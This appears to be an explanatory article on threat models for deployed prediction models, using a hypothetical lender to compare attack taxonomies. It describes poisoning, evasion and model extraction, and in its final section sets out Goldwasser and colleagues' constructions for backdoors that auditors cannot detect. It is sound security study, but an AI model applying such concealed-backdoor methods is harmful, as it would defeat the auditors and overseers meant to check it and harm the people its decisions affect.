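# Threat models for deployed prediction systems: insiders, competitors and outside users

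## Who attacks a prediction model and what they gain

A deployed prediction model is a trained statistical model in everyday use that turns an input, such as a loan application, into a score, a class or a forecast. The result determines, for example, whether a bank lends, a fund buys or sells, or a phone unlocks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that such models still dominate the industrial use of artificial intelligence, ahead of systems that generate text and images.

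Because money or access depends on a prediction model's output, some people gain by making the output wrong, copying the model, or finding out whose data was used to train it. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these attacks, concentrating on those that exploit the way a model derives its behaviour from data. It leaves stolen passwords and unpatched servers to ordinary computer security, although a real attacker has no reason to use only one kind of attack.

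### A lender and its model

A hypothetical lender that offers £10,000 loans can illustrate the attacks. It earns £800 from a borrower who repays and loses an average of £9,200 on one who defaults. Its model takes seven facts about an applicant (age, income, existing debt, years in the job, years at the address, missed payments, purpose of the loan) and returns p, the probability that the applicant will default. The expected profit on a loan, in pounds, is (1 − p) × 800 − p × 9,200, which is positive when p is below 0.08. So the lender sets its cut-off at 8% and approves everyone below it.

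Dana applies for a loan, scores 11%, and the lender refuses her. On these figures, lending to her would have lost £300 on average. An applicant who scores 5% is worth £300 to whoever lends to them.

Dana first dealt with the lender at the data collection stage. Three years ago she took out a small loan and repaid it, and that application is now a row in the training data, with her seven facts and the label "repaid". Dana filled in the form, a clerk typed it up, a credit bureau supplied the data on missed payments, and an outside collections firm recorded how the loan ended. In training, two data scientists and a consultant fit the model to a hundred thousand such rows, using free software packages that strangers maintain. Training produces the parameters, the numbers that determine what the model returns for any input. The lender stores them in a file on a cloud provider's server, where its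 own engineers and the provider's administrators can access them.

The scoring service is the program that takes Dana's new application, loads the parameters and returns 11%. The engineers who run it are often not the people who built the model. Gupta and Galinkin (2020), in *Green Lighting ML*, describe this hand-off as a security problem in itself, because the deploying engineers may not know the model's details and therefore its weak points. Applicants and loan brokers also reach the service, through a web form. The decision is the last stage. A risk manager sets the cut-off, a loan officer can override a refusal, and Dana sees only the answer. If she had got the loan, her repayments would have become another training row, so applicants are involved in the first stage as well as the last.

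Most academic research looks at the model alone, but the developers studied in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) thought about whole workflows with many components. The developers' view is more useful for identifying who can attack, because most of the people in Dana's story never touch the model itself.

### Three attackers

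An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier with authorised access to the model's data, code or parameters. A data scientist may want to help a friend who scores 11%. A loan officer who earns a £50 bonus for every approval gains £50 from approving a borrower like Dana, while the lender loses £300.

How much an insider can do depends on how many stages one person controls. *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* (2019), a post from the software company H2O.ai, describes a hypothetical malicious recruit at a "small disorganized lender" where the same person is allowed to alter the training data, build the model and deploy it. At a large firm, the recruit would have to collect those permissions slowly. The US Department of Homeland Security wrote in *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) that insiders know an organisation's vulnerabilities and may have created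 them on purpose. The department was writing about infrastructure, but whoever writes the lender's scoring code also knows which fields nobody checks. Contributors to the same assessment thought third-party insiders were an underestimated threat. For the lender, those third parties are the credit bureau, the collections firm and the cloud provider.

A competitor is a rival organisation that gains by copying the model, learning its secrets or making it perform worse. The lender paid for years of loans, including ones that went bad, to get its training data. A rival that copies the model avoids that expense and can undercut the lender on price. It can also use the copy to find good borrowers whom the lender scores as too risky. If the rival can sabotage the model so that applicants with a 5% risk of default score above the cut-off, each wrongful refusal leaves £300 of expected profit for competitors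 to win. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* lists lowering a service's quality to drive its users to a competitor among the ordinary motives for attacking software.

An outside user is a person with no inside access who sends inputs to the model or whose data the model scores. Dana, for example, wants approval, but she gets only one answer per application and can change only what she writes on the form. If she tricks the model into approving her, she gains at the lender's expense if the model's 11% figure is right, but the lender benefits too if the model has misjudged her. "Attacker" is therefore an awkward word for some outside users.

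"Insider", "competitor" and "outside user" describe an attacker's relationship to the lender, which does not always determine their access. A competitor can get the same access as Dana by filling in the web form, or an insider's access by bribing a data scientist.

### What attacks break, and how

Security engineers sort attacks by the property each one breaks: integrity, availability or confidentiality. Integrity means that the system's outputs are correct. Vassilev and colleagues define an attack on integrity as one that forces the system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. A prediction of 6% for the data scientist's friend is an example. Availability means that people can use the service. A rival can break it by flooding the scoring service with requests until real applicants give up, or by corrupting the model until its scores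 are worthless. Confidentiality means that the model and the data stay secret. Much of the machine-learning literature calls this property "privacy", whether the secret is Dana's income or the lender's parameters.

*Poisoning* changes the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The data scientist finds past defaulters who resemble the friend, relabels them "repaid" and retrains, and the friend's score drops below the cut-off without any change to the friend's application. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger, such as a declared income of exactly £31,313. The lender's tests look normal because ordinary applicants do not declare that sum. An attacker who plants the backdoor through the training data must control both the training rows and a later application. According to NIST's vocabulary, backdoor attacks are the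 only ones in the literature that require both kinds of control, though an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor there instead.

*Evasion* changes an input at prediction time so that the model gives the output the attacker wants. If f is the model and x is Dana's true application, she wants a change δ such that f(x + δ) < 0.08. With images, researchers usually want δ to be too small for a human to notice. On a loan form, δ is limited instead by what the lender verifies. Dana can describe a loan to pay off her credit cards as home improvement more easily than she can forge a payslip. *Impersonation* uses the data of another person, real or typical, to get the prediction that person would get. Dana might copy the profile of a nurse with twelve years in the same job, or apply in the nurse's name. Her application would then look ordinary, whereas evasion can produce a combination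 of facts that no real borrower has.

Other attacks take information out of the system. *Model extraction* reconstructs a model, or its behaviour, from its outputs in response to queries. A rival might send 5,000 made-up applications through the web form, record the results, and train a *surrogate model*, which is a model trained to imitate another. The rival may want the surrogate for its own business or for practice, since anyone who holds it can try a thousand versions of an application without the lender seeing any of them. *Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, can be the same procedure. It is lawful and routine with one's own models, as when the lender compresses a slow model into a fast one, but disputed when the outputs come from a rival whose terms forbid it.

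An attacker uses *membership inference* to find out whether a given record was in the training data. Dana's record was, because of her old loan. *Security and Privacy* explains that a model is usually more confident about inputs close to its training data, so the attacker looks for that extra confidence. How much this matters depends on the data. If the lender had trained a model only on customers who went bankrupt, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their bankruptcy.

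All of this is easier for someone who can see inside the model. *White-box access* means seeing a model's internals, and *black-box access* means seeing only its answers to queries. The data scientist has white-box access. Dana has a limited form of black-box access, since the lender tells her yes or no but not the 11%. If she knew the number, she could change one field at a time and see whether she was getting closer to 8%. She can't tell that from a refusal alone. The ability to see a model's internals is also separate from the ability to change them. An auditor, for example, may be able to read every parameter without being able to alter any.

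### Why "secure" needs a threat model

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Without one, the sentence "our scoring service is secure" has no definite meaning. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) takes its definition of a vulnerability from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws. The Center defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, so a system can have one only if there is at least an implicit policy about what must not happen.

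Suppose the lender writes down two threat models. In one, an applicant applies once a month, can misstate the loan's purpose and the years at the address, and sees only yes or no. In the other, a data scientist knows everything about the system and can change 200 of the 100,000 labels. The same prediction model may be secure against the applicant but vulnerable to the data scientist. If a consultant tested only the first threat model and reported that the system was secure, that finding would not cover attacks by the lender's staff.

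The assumptions about an attacker also affect what a test result shows. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to analyse them is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. A successful white-box attack on the lender's model is therefore evidence that the data scientist could attack it, but only weak evidence that Dana could. The strongest attacker doesn't always deserve the most attention, because a crude attack that hundreds of applicants try every week can cost the lender more than a sophisticated one that nobody attempts.

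### Hall's six attacks

*Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, which Patrick Hall wrote for the publisher O'Reilly in 2019, is an early statement of this approach for ordinary business models. Hall was a senior director at H2O.ai, and in the same year he co-wrote *Warning Signs*, a report on privacy and security in machine learning, with Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, Brenda Leong and Andrew Burt. He noticed that much of the academic literature dealt with deep learning and encryption, but few practitioners he knew used either. His essay covers linear and tree-based models trained on fixed data sets, such as the lender's model. It describes six attacks and proposes defences against each.

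1. Data poisoning. An employee, consultant or contractor alters labels so that the model awards large loans, large discounts or small insurance premiums to people like themselves. In a spiteful variant the attacker trains the model to deny a group of people what they deserve. A quieter one adds harmless-looking columns to the data and later uses their values to change predictions.
2. Watermark attacks, Hall's name for backdoors. Someone with access to the production code inserts a rule that recognises an age of 0 together with 99 years at an address, and returns a favourable prediction.
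3. Inversion by surrogate model, which is model extraction. The attacker collects many predictions, trains a surrogate on them, and uses it to plan other attacks or to start reconstructing sensitive training data.
4. Membership inference by surrogate model. After training a surrogate, the attacker trains a second model to tell the rows that went into the surrogate from rows that did not. Turned on the original, this second model indicates whether a given row was in the original's training data.
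5. Adversarial examples, which are evasion. By trial and error, with a surrogate, or by talking the information out of an employee, the attacker learns which row of data brings a large loan or avoids a denial of parole.
6. Impersonation. The attacker learns what kind of customer a casino's model rewards with a free room, falsifies their own details to match, and perhaps passes the recipe on.

In the second attack, an insider plants the trigger in the code around the model. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and leaves the training data and parameters unchanged, so it is closer to ordinary software sabotage than to the backdoors that researchers train into models. The vocabulary was also unsettled in other ways. Hall counts predictions that wrongly hurt other people as attacks on availability, though NIST's definition of an integrity violation would fit at least as well.

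Hall called the six "plausible attack vectors" but did not claim to have observed them. He said that he was no security expert and described the exercise as brainstorming. The closest thing to a recorded case in his list is the work of ProPublica journalists, who matched outside data to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial model that predicts reoffending, but their work was not an attack for gain. The H2O.ai post is a synopsis of the essay that names five attacks and omits membership inference. It makes a stronger claim, that practitioners agree such attacks will probably happen, but this is a forecast based on conversations. The essay does establish that each attack needs only access that somebody at or near a typical company already has.

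O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter from a book on high-risk uses, starts with the attacker rather than the technique. It separates manipulation by insiders from manipulation and theft by outsiders, and adds malicious code hidden in third-party components. The table below groups the lender's attackers in a similar way, with a separate row for the competitor. It is a first approximation based on definitions and plausible scenarios, to be tested against proofs, experiments and recorded cases.

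| Attacker | Usual access | Usual gain | Usual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider (employee, contractor, supplier) | Training data, code or parameters; often white-box | A loan for a friend, a larger bonus | Poisoning, backdoor |
| Competitor | Black-box queries, as a customer or through a broker | A model without the cost of building it; the lender's lost customers | Model extraction; sometimes poisoning or flooding the service |
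| Outside user (applicant) | The application form and a yes or no | Approval | Evasion, impersonation |

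## How threats are classified

Most published schemes classify attacks on prediction models by what the attacker can do and what the attack breaks, rather than by who the attacker is. The schemes differ enough that the same act of sabotage can fall into different categories depending on the scheme.

### Three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, worked out an early scheme for intrusion detection systems, programs that read network traffic and mark each event as normal or as an intrusion. They placed attacks on three axes:

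- Influence. A causative attack changes the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model, or analyses it offline, to discover something about it.
- Specificity. A targeted attack aims at one input or a small set. In an indiscriminate attack, any error of the right kind will do. Most attacks fall somewhere between these ends.
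- Security violation. An integrity attack makes the system class an intrusion as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless.

In the lender's case, an applicant who will default corresponds to an intrusion. The data scientist carries out a causative, targeted attack on integrity by relabeling past defaulters so that the model approves a friend who will not repay. Dana carries out an exploratory attack when she tries one loan purpose after another.

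Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, kept the axes and counted at least eight classes of attack, since the axes are independent and each has two ends. They also tied availability more closely to false positives, because a filter that blocks harmless input denies service to whoever sent it. Suppose a rival poisons the lender's data so that the model refuses nurses with a 5% risk of default. This is an attack on availability by the 2010 definitions, but it looks more like an attack on integrity by NIST's, because the service still answers promptly and its answers suit the attacker. If the poison ruined every applicant's score, it would count as an attack on availability under both. Patrick Hall counts wrongful refusals as availability attacks, which is odd by NIST's standard but fits the older scheme. He knew some of that scheme's vocabulary, since he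 mentions in his O'Reilly essay that data poisoning attacks are also called "causative" attacks.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with NIST's later report, describes the scheme as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H. The attacker, who may know H, chooses a procedure A(train) for corrupting the training data and a procedure A(eval) for corrupting later inputs. Running H on the corrupted training data produces the model f. The players then compare f(x) with the true label y for each later input. Influence determines which procedures the attacker can use, so an exploratory attacker has no A(train). Specificity and security violation determine which errors the attacker wants. At the lender, A(train) could be the data scientist's relabelling of 200 rows, and A(eval) is whatever Dana writes on her form.

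A rival who copies the model causes no errors, so neither violation in the 2006 scheme covers copying. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information. Their definition focuses on users' secrets and the information used in training, so it only loosely covers the lender's own trade secret.

### Knowledge and the attack surface

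The axes do not cover what the attacker knows. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often some or all of the training data, because they preferred overestimating an attacker to underestimating one.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) treats the attacker's knowledge as a separate category, alongside goal, capability and strategy. An attacker may know each of the training data, the features (the lender's seven facts), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters exactly, approximately or not at all. Capability covers whether the attacker can influence training or later inputs, and how far the attacker can change the data. Strategy is then an optimisation problem. Let θ be what the attacker knows and Φ(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could submit. The attacker picks the x′ in Φ(x) that maximises A(x′, θ),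 where A measures success at the attacker's goal.

For Dana, Φ(x) contains forms that misstate the loan's purpose and her years at her address, and A rises as her estimate of her own score falls. Because θ and Φ are separate terms, a tester can vary one while holding the other fixed. Giving Dana the parameters changes θ but not Φ, because the lender still checks her payslip.

The threat model of Papernot and colleagues (2016) starts from the system instead. It consists of an attack surface, the adversary's capabilities and the adversary's goals, according to the summary in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022). The attack surface is the set of points where someone can interfere: the collection of data, its processing, the model, and the delivery of the output to the system that acts on it. At the lender, these include the web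 form, the credit bureau's feed, the parameter file and the message that carries "11%" to the loan officer's screen. An employee who changes that message to "6%" attacks the output without changing any data the model reads, a kind of attack that Huang and colleagues' game does not include.

In Papernot's scheme, an attacker at the training stage may be able to read the data, which is enough to train a surrogate model. A more capable attacker may also inject new rows, modify existing ones or corrupt the learning logic. Pauling and colleagues consider attacks on the logic extremely powerful and very hard to defend against. At prediction time, the scheme separates white-box from black-box attackers. It groups attackers' goals by whether they target confidentiality, integrity or availability.

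### NIST's current scheme

NIST published its guidelines on these attacks in January 2024. The final edition, published in March 2025, restructured the section on generative AI and added an index of attacks. It is the current edition, and NIST's page for it lists no successor. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index, which it plans to correct in a later revision, so any identifiers copied from the index into a register are worth checking.

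Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They divide systems into predictive AI, which includes the lender's model, and generative AI, which produces text or images. The index has these classes:

| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, model poisoning, energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection |
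| Integrity | Evasion, black-box evasion, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, clean-label poisoning, clean-label backdoor, model poisoning | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, misaligned outputs |
| Privacy | Model extraction, reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, backdoor poisoning, membership inference, prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions, training data attacks, data extraction, compromise of connected resources |
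| Misuse | None | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Energy-latency attacks are queries that make a model slow or expensive to run. Reconstruction recovers the contents of training records. Property inference reveals a fact about the data set as a whole, such as the proportion of the lender's past borrowers who were self-employed. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves them in a document or web page for the model to find. Misuse covers attempts to get round developers' restrictions on harmful uses.

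The classes overlap because one technique can serve several goals. Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the parameters, has three identifiers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain. "Supply chain" is an odd heading because it refers to a route into the system rather than a property that an attack breaks.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

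- Training data control: inserting or modifying some of the training rows.
- Model control: changing the parameters.
- Testing data control: altering inputs at prediction time, as Dana does when she misstates a loan's purpose.
- Source code control: changing the code of the learning algorithm or of a third-party library that it uses.
- Query access: submitting inputs and receiving predictions.
- Label limit: a restriction rather than a power. The attacker can alter training rows but cannot choose their labels, which is the "clean-label" case in the index.

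Threat models classify an attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or gray-box, which covers the range between the other two. A gray-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or know the parameters but not the training data. Researchers also commonly assume that the attacker has data with the same distribution as the training data and knows which features the model uses. Vassilev and colleagues consider knowledge of the features important in fields such as finance, because models there are trained on features extracted from the raw data in a separate step.

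The scheme does not cover attacks that resemble ordinary hacking. This makes Hall's hidden rule in the scoring code hard to classify, because it is partly a backdoor and partly software sabotage.

### Failures with and without an attacker

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) is a list Microsoft compiled with colleagues at Harvard. It separates eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, from six unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintentional failures include incomplete testing and distributional shift, in which the conditions in use differ from those in training.

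Suppose the lender's training data come from years of steady employment and a recession follows. Loans with a predicted default rate of 5% might start to default at 12%. A poisoned model could produce the same losses, and the lender's accounts would not show which had happened. To distinguish them, the lender would need to know whether anyone caused the losses on purpose.

For each intentional failure, the list shows the property at risk and whether the attacker violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization". It classifies seven of the eleven as involving no such violation, including evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model stealing. The four it classifies as violations are backdoors, tampering with models that other people download, a provider recovering a customer's training data, and conventional software exploits.

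These answers depend on unstated assumptions about the attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that poisoning requires no special privileges, and one of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with the public. But a data scientist who relabels the lender's records needs special privileges and misuses them. For backdoors, Siva Kumar and colleagues picture the attacker as a malicious company to which the victim has outsourced training. An employee who plants a backdoor through the training data fits both the poisoning and backdoor entries, which differ on whether the attack violates access rules.

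Their definition of integrity, an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, has a similar difficulty. Taken literally, it means that neither the data scientist nor Dana violates integrity, since he has permission to edit labels and she modifies only her own form. But the list classifies poisoning and evasion as attacks on integrity. NIST's definition covers both cases because it depends on whether the system meets its intended objectives.

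### Schemes that start with the person

People appear in the older schemes mostly as illustrations. Barreno and colleagues mention an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security filter to block sales traffic to a competitor's web store. Huang and colleagues describe a business owner who sabotages a competitor's spam filter so that customers' orders never arrive. The schemes have no category for competitors, and they classify both attacks as attacks on availability, the same category they would use for a vandal who jams a filter for fun.

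d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2023), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, sort by the attacker's relationship to the organisation. Their *careless insider* has approved access and no bad intent but leaks or misuses information anyway, like a clerk who pastes applicants' records into a public chatbot. The *malicious insider* has approved access and means to abuse it. The *outsider* lacks approved access but intends to get in and do harm. Competitors have no type of their own.

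The boundary between insiders and outsiders is not always clear. The paper gives sending a model specially crafted inputs as an example of an outside attack, but a customer can do that with permission. Dana and a rival with a customer account both have the lender's approval to submit forms. The paper also discusses hired computing firms among the outside threats, whereas the Department of Homeland Security's assessment counts third parties with inside access as insiders.

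The table below applies each scheme to two attacks. In the first, a data scientist adds 200 training rows, each with a declared income of £31,313 and the label "repaid". A friend later applies with that income. In the second, a rival sends 5,000 made-up applications through a broker's account and trains a surrogate model on the answers.

| Scheme | Employee's backdoor | Rival's copying |
|---|---|---|
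| Barreno and colleagues | Causative, targeted, integrity | Exploratory; no matching violation |
| Huang and colleagues | Causative, targeted, integrity | Exploratory, privacy |
| Biggio and Roli | Integrity goal; full knowledge; can change training data and a later input | Privacy goal; little knowledge of the model; can only send queries |
| Papernot and colleagues, as summarised by Pauling and colleagues | Surface: data collection; capability: injection of rows; goal: integrity | Surface: the model, through its answers; capability: black-box queries; goal: confidentiality |
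| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Backdoor poisoning; integrity; training and testing data control; white-box | Model extraction; privacy; query access; black-box or gray-box |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues (Microsoft) | Intentional; poisoning (no access violation) or backdoor (access violation) | Intentional; model stealing; confidentiality; no access violation |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues | Malicious insider | Outsider, though with a customer's permission to query |

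Nearly every entry above the bottom row would stay the same with a different attacker, such as a hacker who broke in and planted the backdoor or a student who copied the model out of curiosity. The bottom row describes the attacker but doesn't identify the attack. "Malicious insider" would still describe the data scientist if he had stolen the customer list and left the model alone.

### Whether the attacker fixes the capability

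d'Aliberti and colleagues write that an attack depends on the attacker's motivation and level of access, and that the attacker's association with the organisation determines these. If that were right, it would not much matter which way anyone sorted, because naming the person would settle the capability. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, treats the matters as separate. Her adversaries may be internal or external to the system, and she lists white-box and black-box access as a further distinction. Four cases at the lender support keeping them apart.

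A rival might bribe a loan officer to get the lender's model. The officer can see scores and override refusals but has no access to the parameter file, so the rival has to bribe a data scientist instead. Both employees are insiders, but they have very different capabilities. It is also unclear who the attacker is, because the employee has the capability while the motive is largely the rival's. D'Aliberti and colleagues' scheme classifies the case as a malicious insider and leaves out the company that paid for the attack.

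A rival with customer accounts has what NIST calls query access, as Dana does, but can send more queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this figure is not specific to loan forms. At one application a month, Dana would need 83 years to send 1,000, while a rival with a hundred accounts would need ten months at the same rate per account. The rival also has its own loan book, which probably resembles the lender's training data, and can read most of the seven facts off the application form, so it starts as a gray-box attacker. Here the attacker's identity does bring some capability, though a data broker with similar records would have the same advantage.

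*A supplier of training data.* The credit bureau supplies one column of the training data, missed payments, for all hundred thousand rows. The collections firm supplies the labels, so the bureau works under NIST's label limit. But the bureau also reports the missed payments of each new applicant. It therefore has partial control of both the training data and later inputs, as a backdoor planted through the data requires. Although its contract makes it an insider, the bureau may never have seen a score, so it can know less about the model's behaviour than any applicant who has been refused.

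*A user with leaked parameters.* Suppose an engineer leaves the parameter file on a public server and Dana finds it. If she can work out how to run the model, she can score every version of her application at home and submit the one with the lowest score. She is still an outside user and can change no more than before, but she now knows more about the model than the loan officer does. Under NIST's grades, she would be a gray-box attacker because she lacks the training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues use "white-box" more loosely, for anyone who knows the algorithm or has the model's source code, so they might well call her a white-box attacker.

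An attacker's relationship to the lender makes some capabilities more likely but doesn't determine any of them. Inferring the relationship from a capability is even less reliable. An investigator who found that someone had altered training rows would have to consider the data scientists, the clerk, the bureau, the collections firm and anyone who had stolen their passwords.

### The case for each ordering

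Sorting threats by capability allows exact statements. Huang and colleagues' game specifies the legal moves and the errors that count, but not who the player is. Someone can test the claim "No change to 200 of the 100,000 labels can bring this applicant's score below 8%" and, for some models, prove it. Testing "No resentful employee can get this applicant a loan" requires first listing what the employee can do. Capability-based results also still hold after a reorganisation. If the lender hands labelling to a new contractor, the claim about 200 labels covers the contractor too.

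The same ordering helps in choosing defences. Barreno and colleagues (2006) proposed defending against causative attacks with regularisation, which penalises complicated models and so leaves less room for an attacker's influence. They proposed hiding information to defend against exploratory attacks. They called this part of their work speculative, and exact statements since then have not led to general guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that most available defences are based on experience of what seems to work.

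Classifying threats by actor takes motive into account. Barreno and colleagues assumed in 2010, for ease of exposition, that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses. They added that their arguments extend to other cost functions, but specifying one requires knowing who the attacker is. The loan officer's bonus is much smaller than the loss it causes the lender, and the lender profits from Dana's deception if the model has misjudged her. The same change to the form can therefore harm or help the lender, and a list of the attacker's capabilities isn't enough to tell which.

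The likelihood of an attack also depends on who could carry it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty applicants a month get loans by misstating the purpose, and the lender loses an average of £300 on each, or £72,000 a year. Suppose also that a data scientist's backdoor would cost the lender £500,000 but has a one-in-fifty chance of happening in any year, for an expected annual loss of £10,000. A ranking by capability would put the data scientist first, although the expected loss from the applicants is about seven times as large.

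Real figures of this kind are scarce. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeat an estimate that insiders cause 55% of cybersecurity incidents, and that 57% of those are intentional. By that estimate, malicious insiders cause about 31% of incidents, careless insiders 24% and outsiders 45%. But the estimate covers cybersecurity incidents in general, most of which need not involve a prediction model, so the lender cannot use it to decide between guarding its labels and guarding its web form.

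Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that a provider's backdoor may not fit existing law well, and that its legal status may depend on the contract between provider and customer. They leave open whether US law on computer misuse covers someone who tampers with a model in a public repository. Model stealing, on their account, breaks no technical access rule, so a lender's claim against a rival would probably need another basis, such as the lender's terms of use. The lender would have no claim against a security consultant it had hired to send the same 5,000 queries.

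## What can be proved about insiders and gaming users

Theorists have proved results about two of the lender's attackers, the insider who trains the model and the applicant who adapts to it. Cryptographers have studied what an auditor could ever find in a model the insider trained, and game theorists have studied where a lender should put its cut-off when applicants respond to it. A proof holds only for the capabilities and motives it assumes, so applying one to the lender mostly means checking its assumptions.

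### A trainer with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that outsources the training of its loan model to a malicious company called Snoogle. The model is accurate on the applications the bank held back for testing. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves their loans. At the lender, the consultant who helps train the model could do the same.

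They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a model and returns it with a secret key. The second, Activate, takes the key and any application x, and returns a similar application x′ on which the model gives the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell models made by Backdoor from models made by the honest training procedure. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a security parameter that works roughly like the length of a key. The test may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in n.

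A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot detect it. It is *white-box undetectable* if the tester still cannot detect it after reading every parameter and the training data. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the tester's access, whereas threat models usually use them to describe the attacker's. In both cases the attacker, Snoogle, built the model and knows everything about it.

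Their black-box construction uses a digital signature. Someone who signs documents digitally holds two keys: a secret one that produces signatures and a public one that lets anybody check them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Snoogle adds a signature checker, with the public key inside it, to an ordinary model h. The new model reads each application as three parts: most of the facts (w), one bit for the desired decision (y), and some spare bits (σ) that might hold a signature. It then follows this rule:

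- If σ is a valid signature on (w, y), return the decision that y requests.
- Otherwise, return h's usual answer.

Snoogle cleans a customer's profile by signing the customer's facts with the secret key and writing the signature into the spare bits. An ordinary applicant has almost no chance of submitting a valid signature by accident, so the model treats everyone else as h would.

The proof is that the two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. The construction works for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that a customer who has bought even a hundred cleaned profiles cannot work out how to clean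 another.

### What a querying auditor learns

An auditor who sends ten million applications to such a model and sees nothing odd has learned nothing about whether it contains a signature backdoor. Better test software would not help, because the proof covers every efficient way of choosing the queries. The queries do show that the model is accurate on ordinary applicants and lacks some cruder triggers, but they cannot justify certifying that it has no backdoor unless the auditor also trusts whoever trained it.

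Even retraining the delivered model a little may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network holds three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent does not adjust the weights.

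The theorem, however, requires the input to be longer than the signature, and signatures in common use run to several hundred bits. The lender's form has seven facts and holds only about 80 bits, even if it records income and debt to the penny, up to £1 million each. If the lender verifies everything except the loan's purpose (say, 16 options) and the years at the address (64 values), an applicant can freely choose just ten bits, or 1,024 combinations. An auditor could try them all on a refused application within minutes. The danger grows with free text, scanned documents and long transaction histories, where one fact has many equivalent versions. A street address, for example, can be written with "Street", "St." or "st".

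### Backdoors in the random numbers

An auditor who reads the code of the signature model may notice the checker, since the construction makes no effort to hide it. To defeat white-box auditors, Goldwasser and colleagues had to restrict themselves to particular kinds of model. Their main example is a model trained with random Fourier features. It combines an input x with many random vectors g and passes each result through a cosine:

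φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x, and b is a random shift. Training sets only the weights in the model's sum of cosines.

An honest trainer draws each g from a normal distribution, while the malicious trainer uses a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden pattern. For one secret vector k, ⟨g, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5, for nearly every g. Adding k to an input shifts the angle in nearly every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. As a result, φ(x + k) ≈ −φ(x), and the decision reverses. Finding the pattern without knowing k would require solving problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

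| Construction | Models covered | Auditor who cannot detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any model with long enough inputs | One who can only query | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosines and random first-layer weights | One who reads all parameters and training data | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
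| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and random first-layer weights | One who reads all parameters and training data | Sparse principal component analysis, a search for a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard |

The lender's model is linear or tree-based, so only the top row applies to it. The lower rows also don't apply to most neural networks in use, because their developers train every layer instead of leaving the first one random.

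In the Fourier construction, every trigger adds the same k, so anyone who compares one original application with its cleaned version learns the key and can use it on any other application. The signature construction doesn't have this weakness. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that was both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

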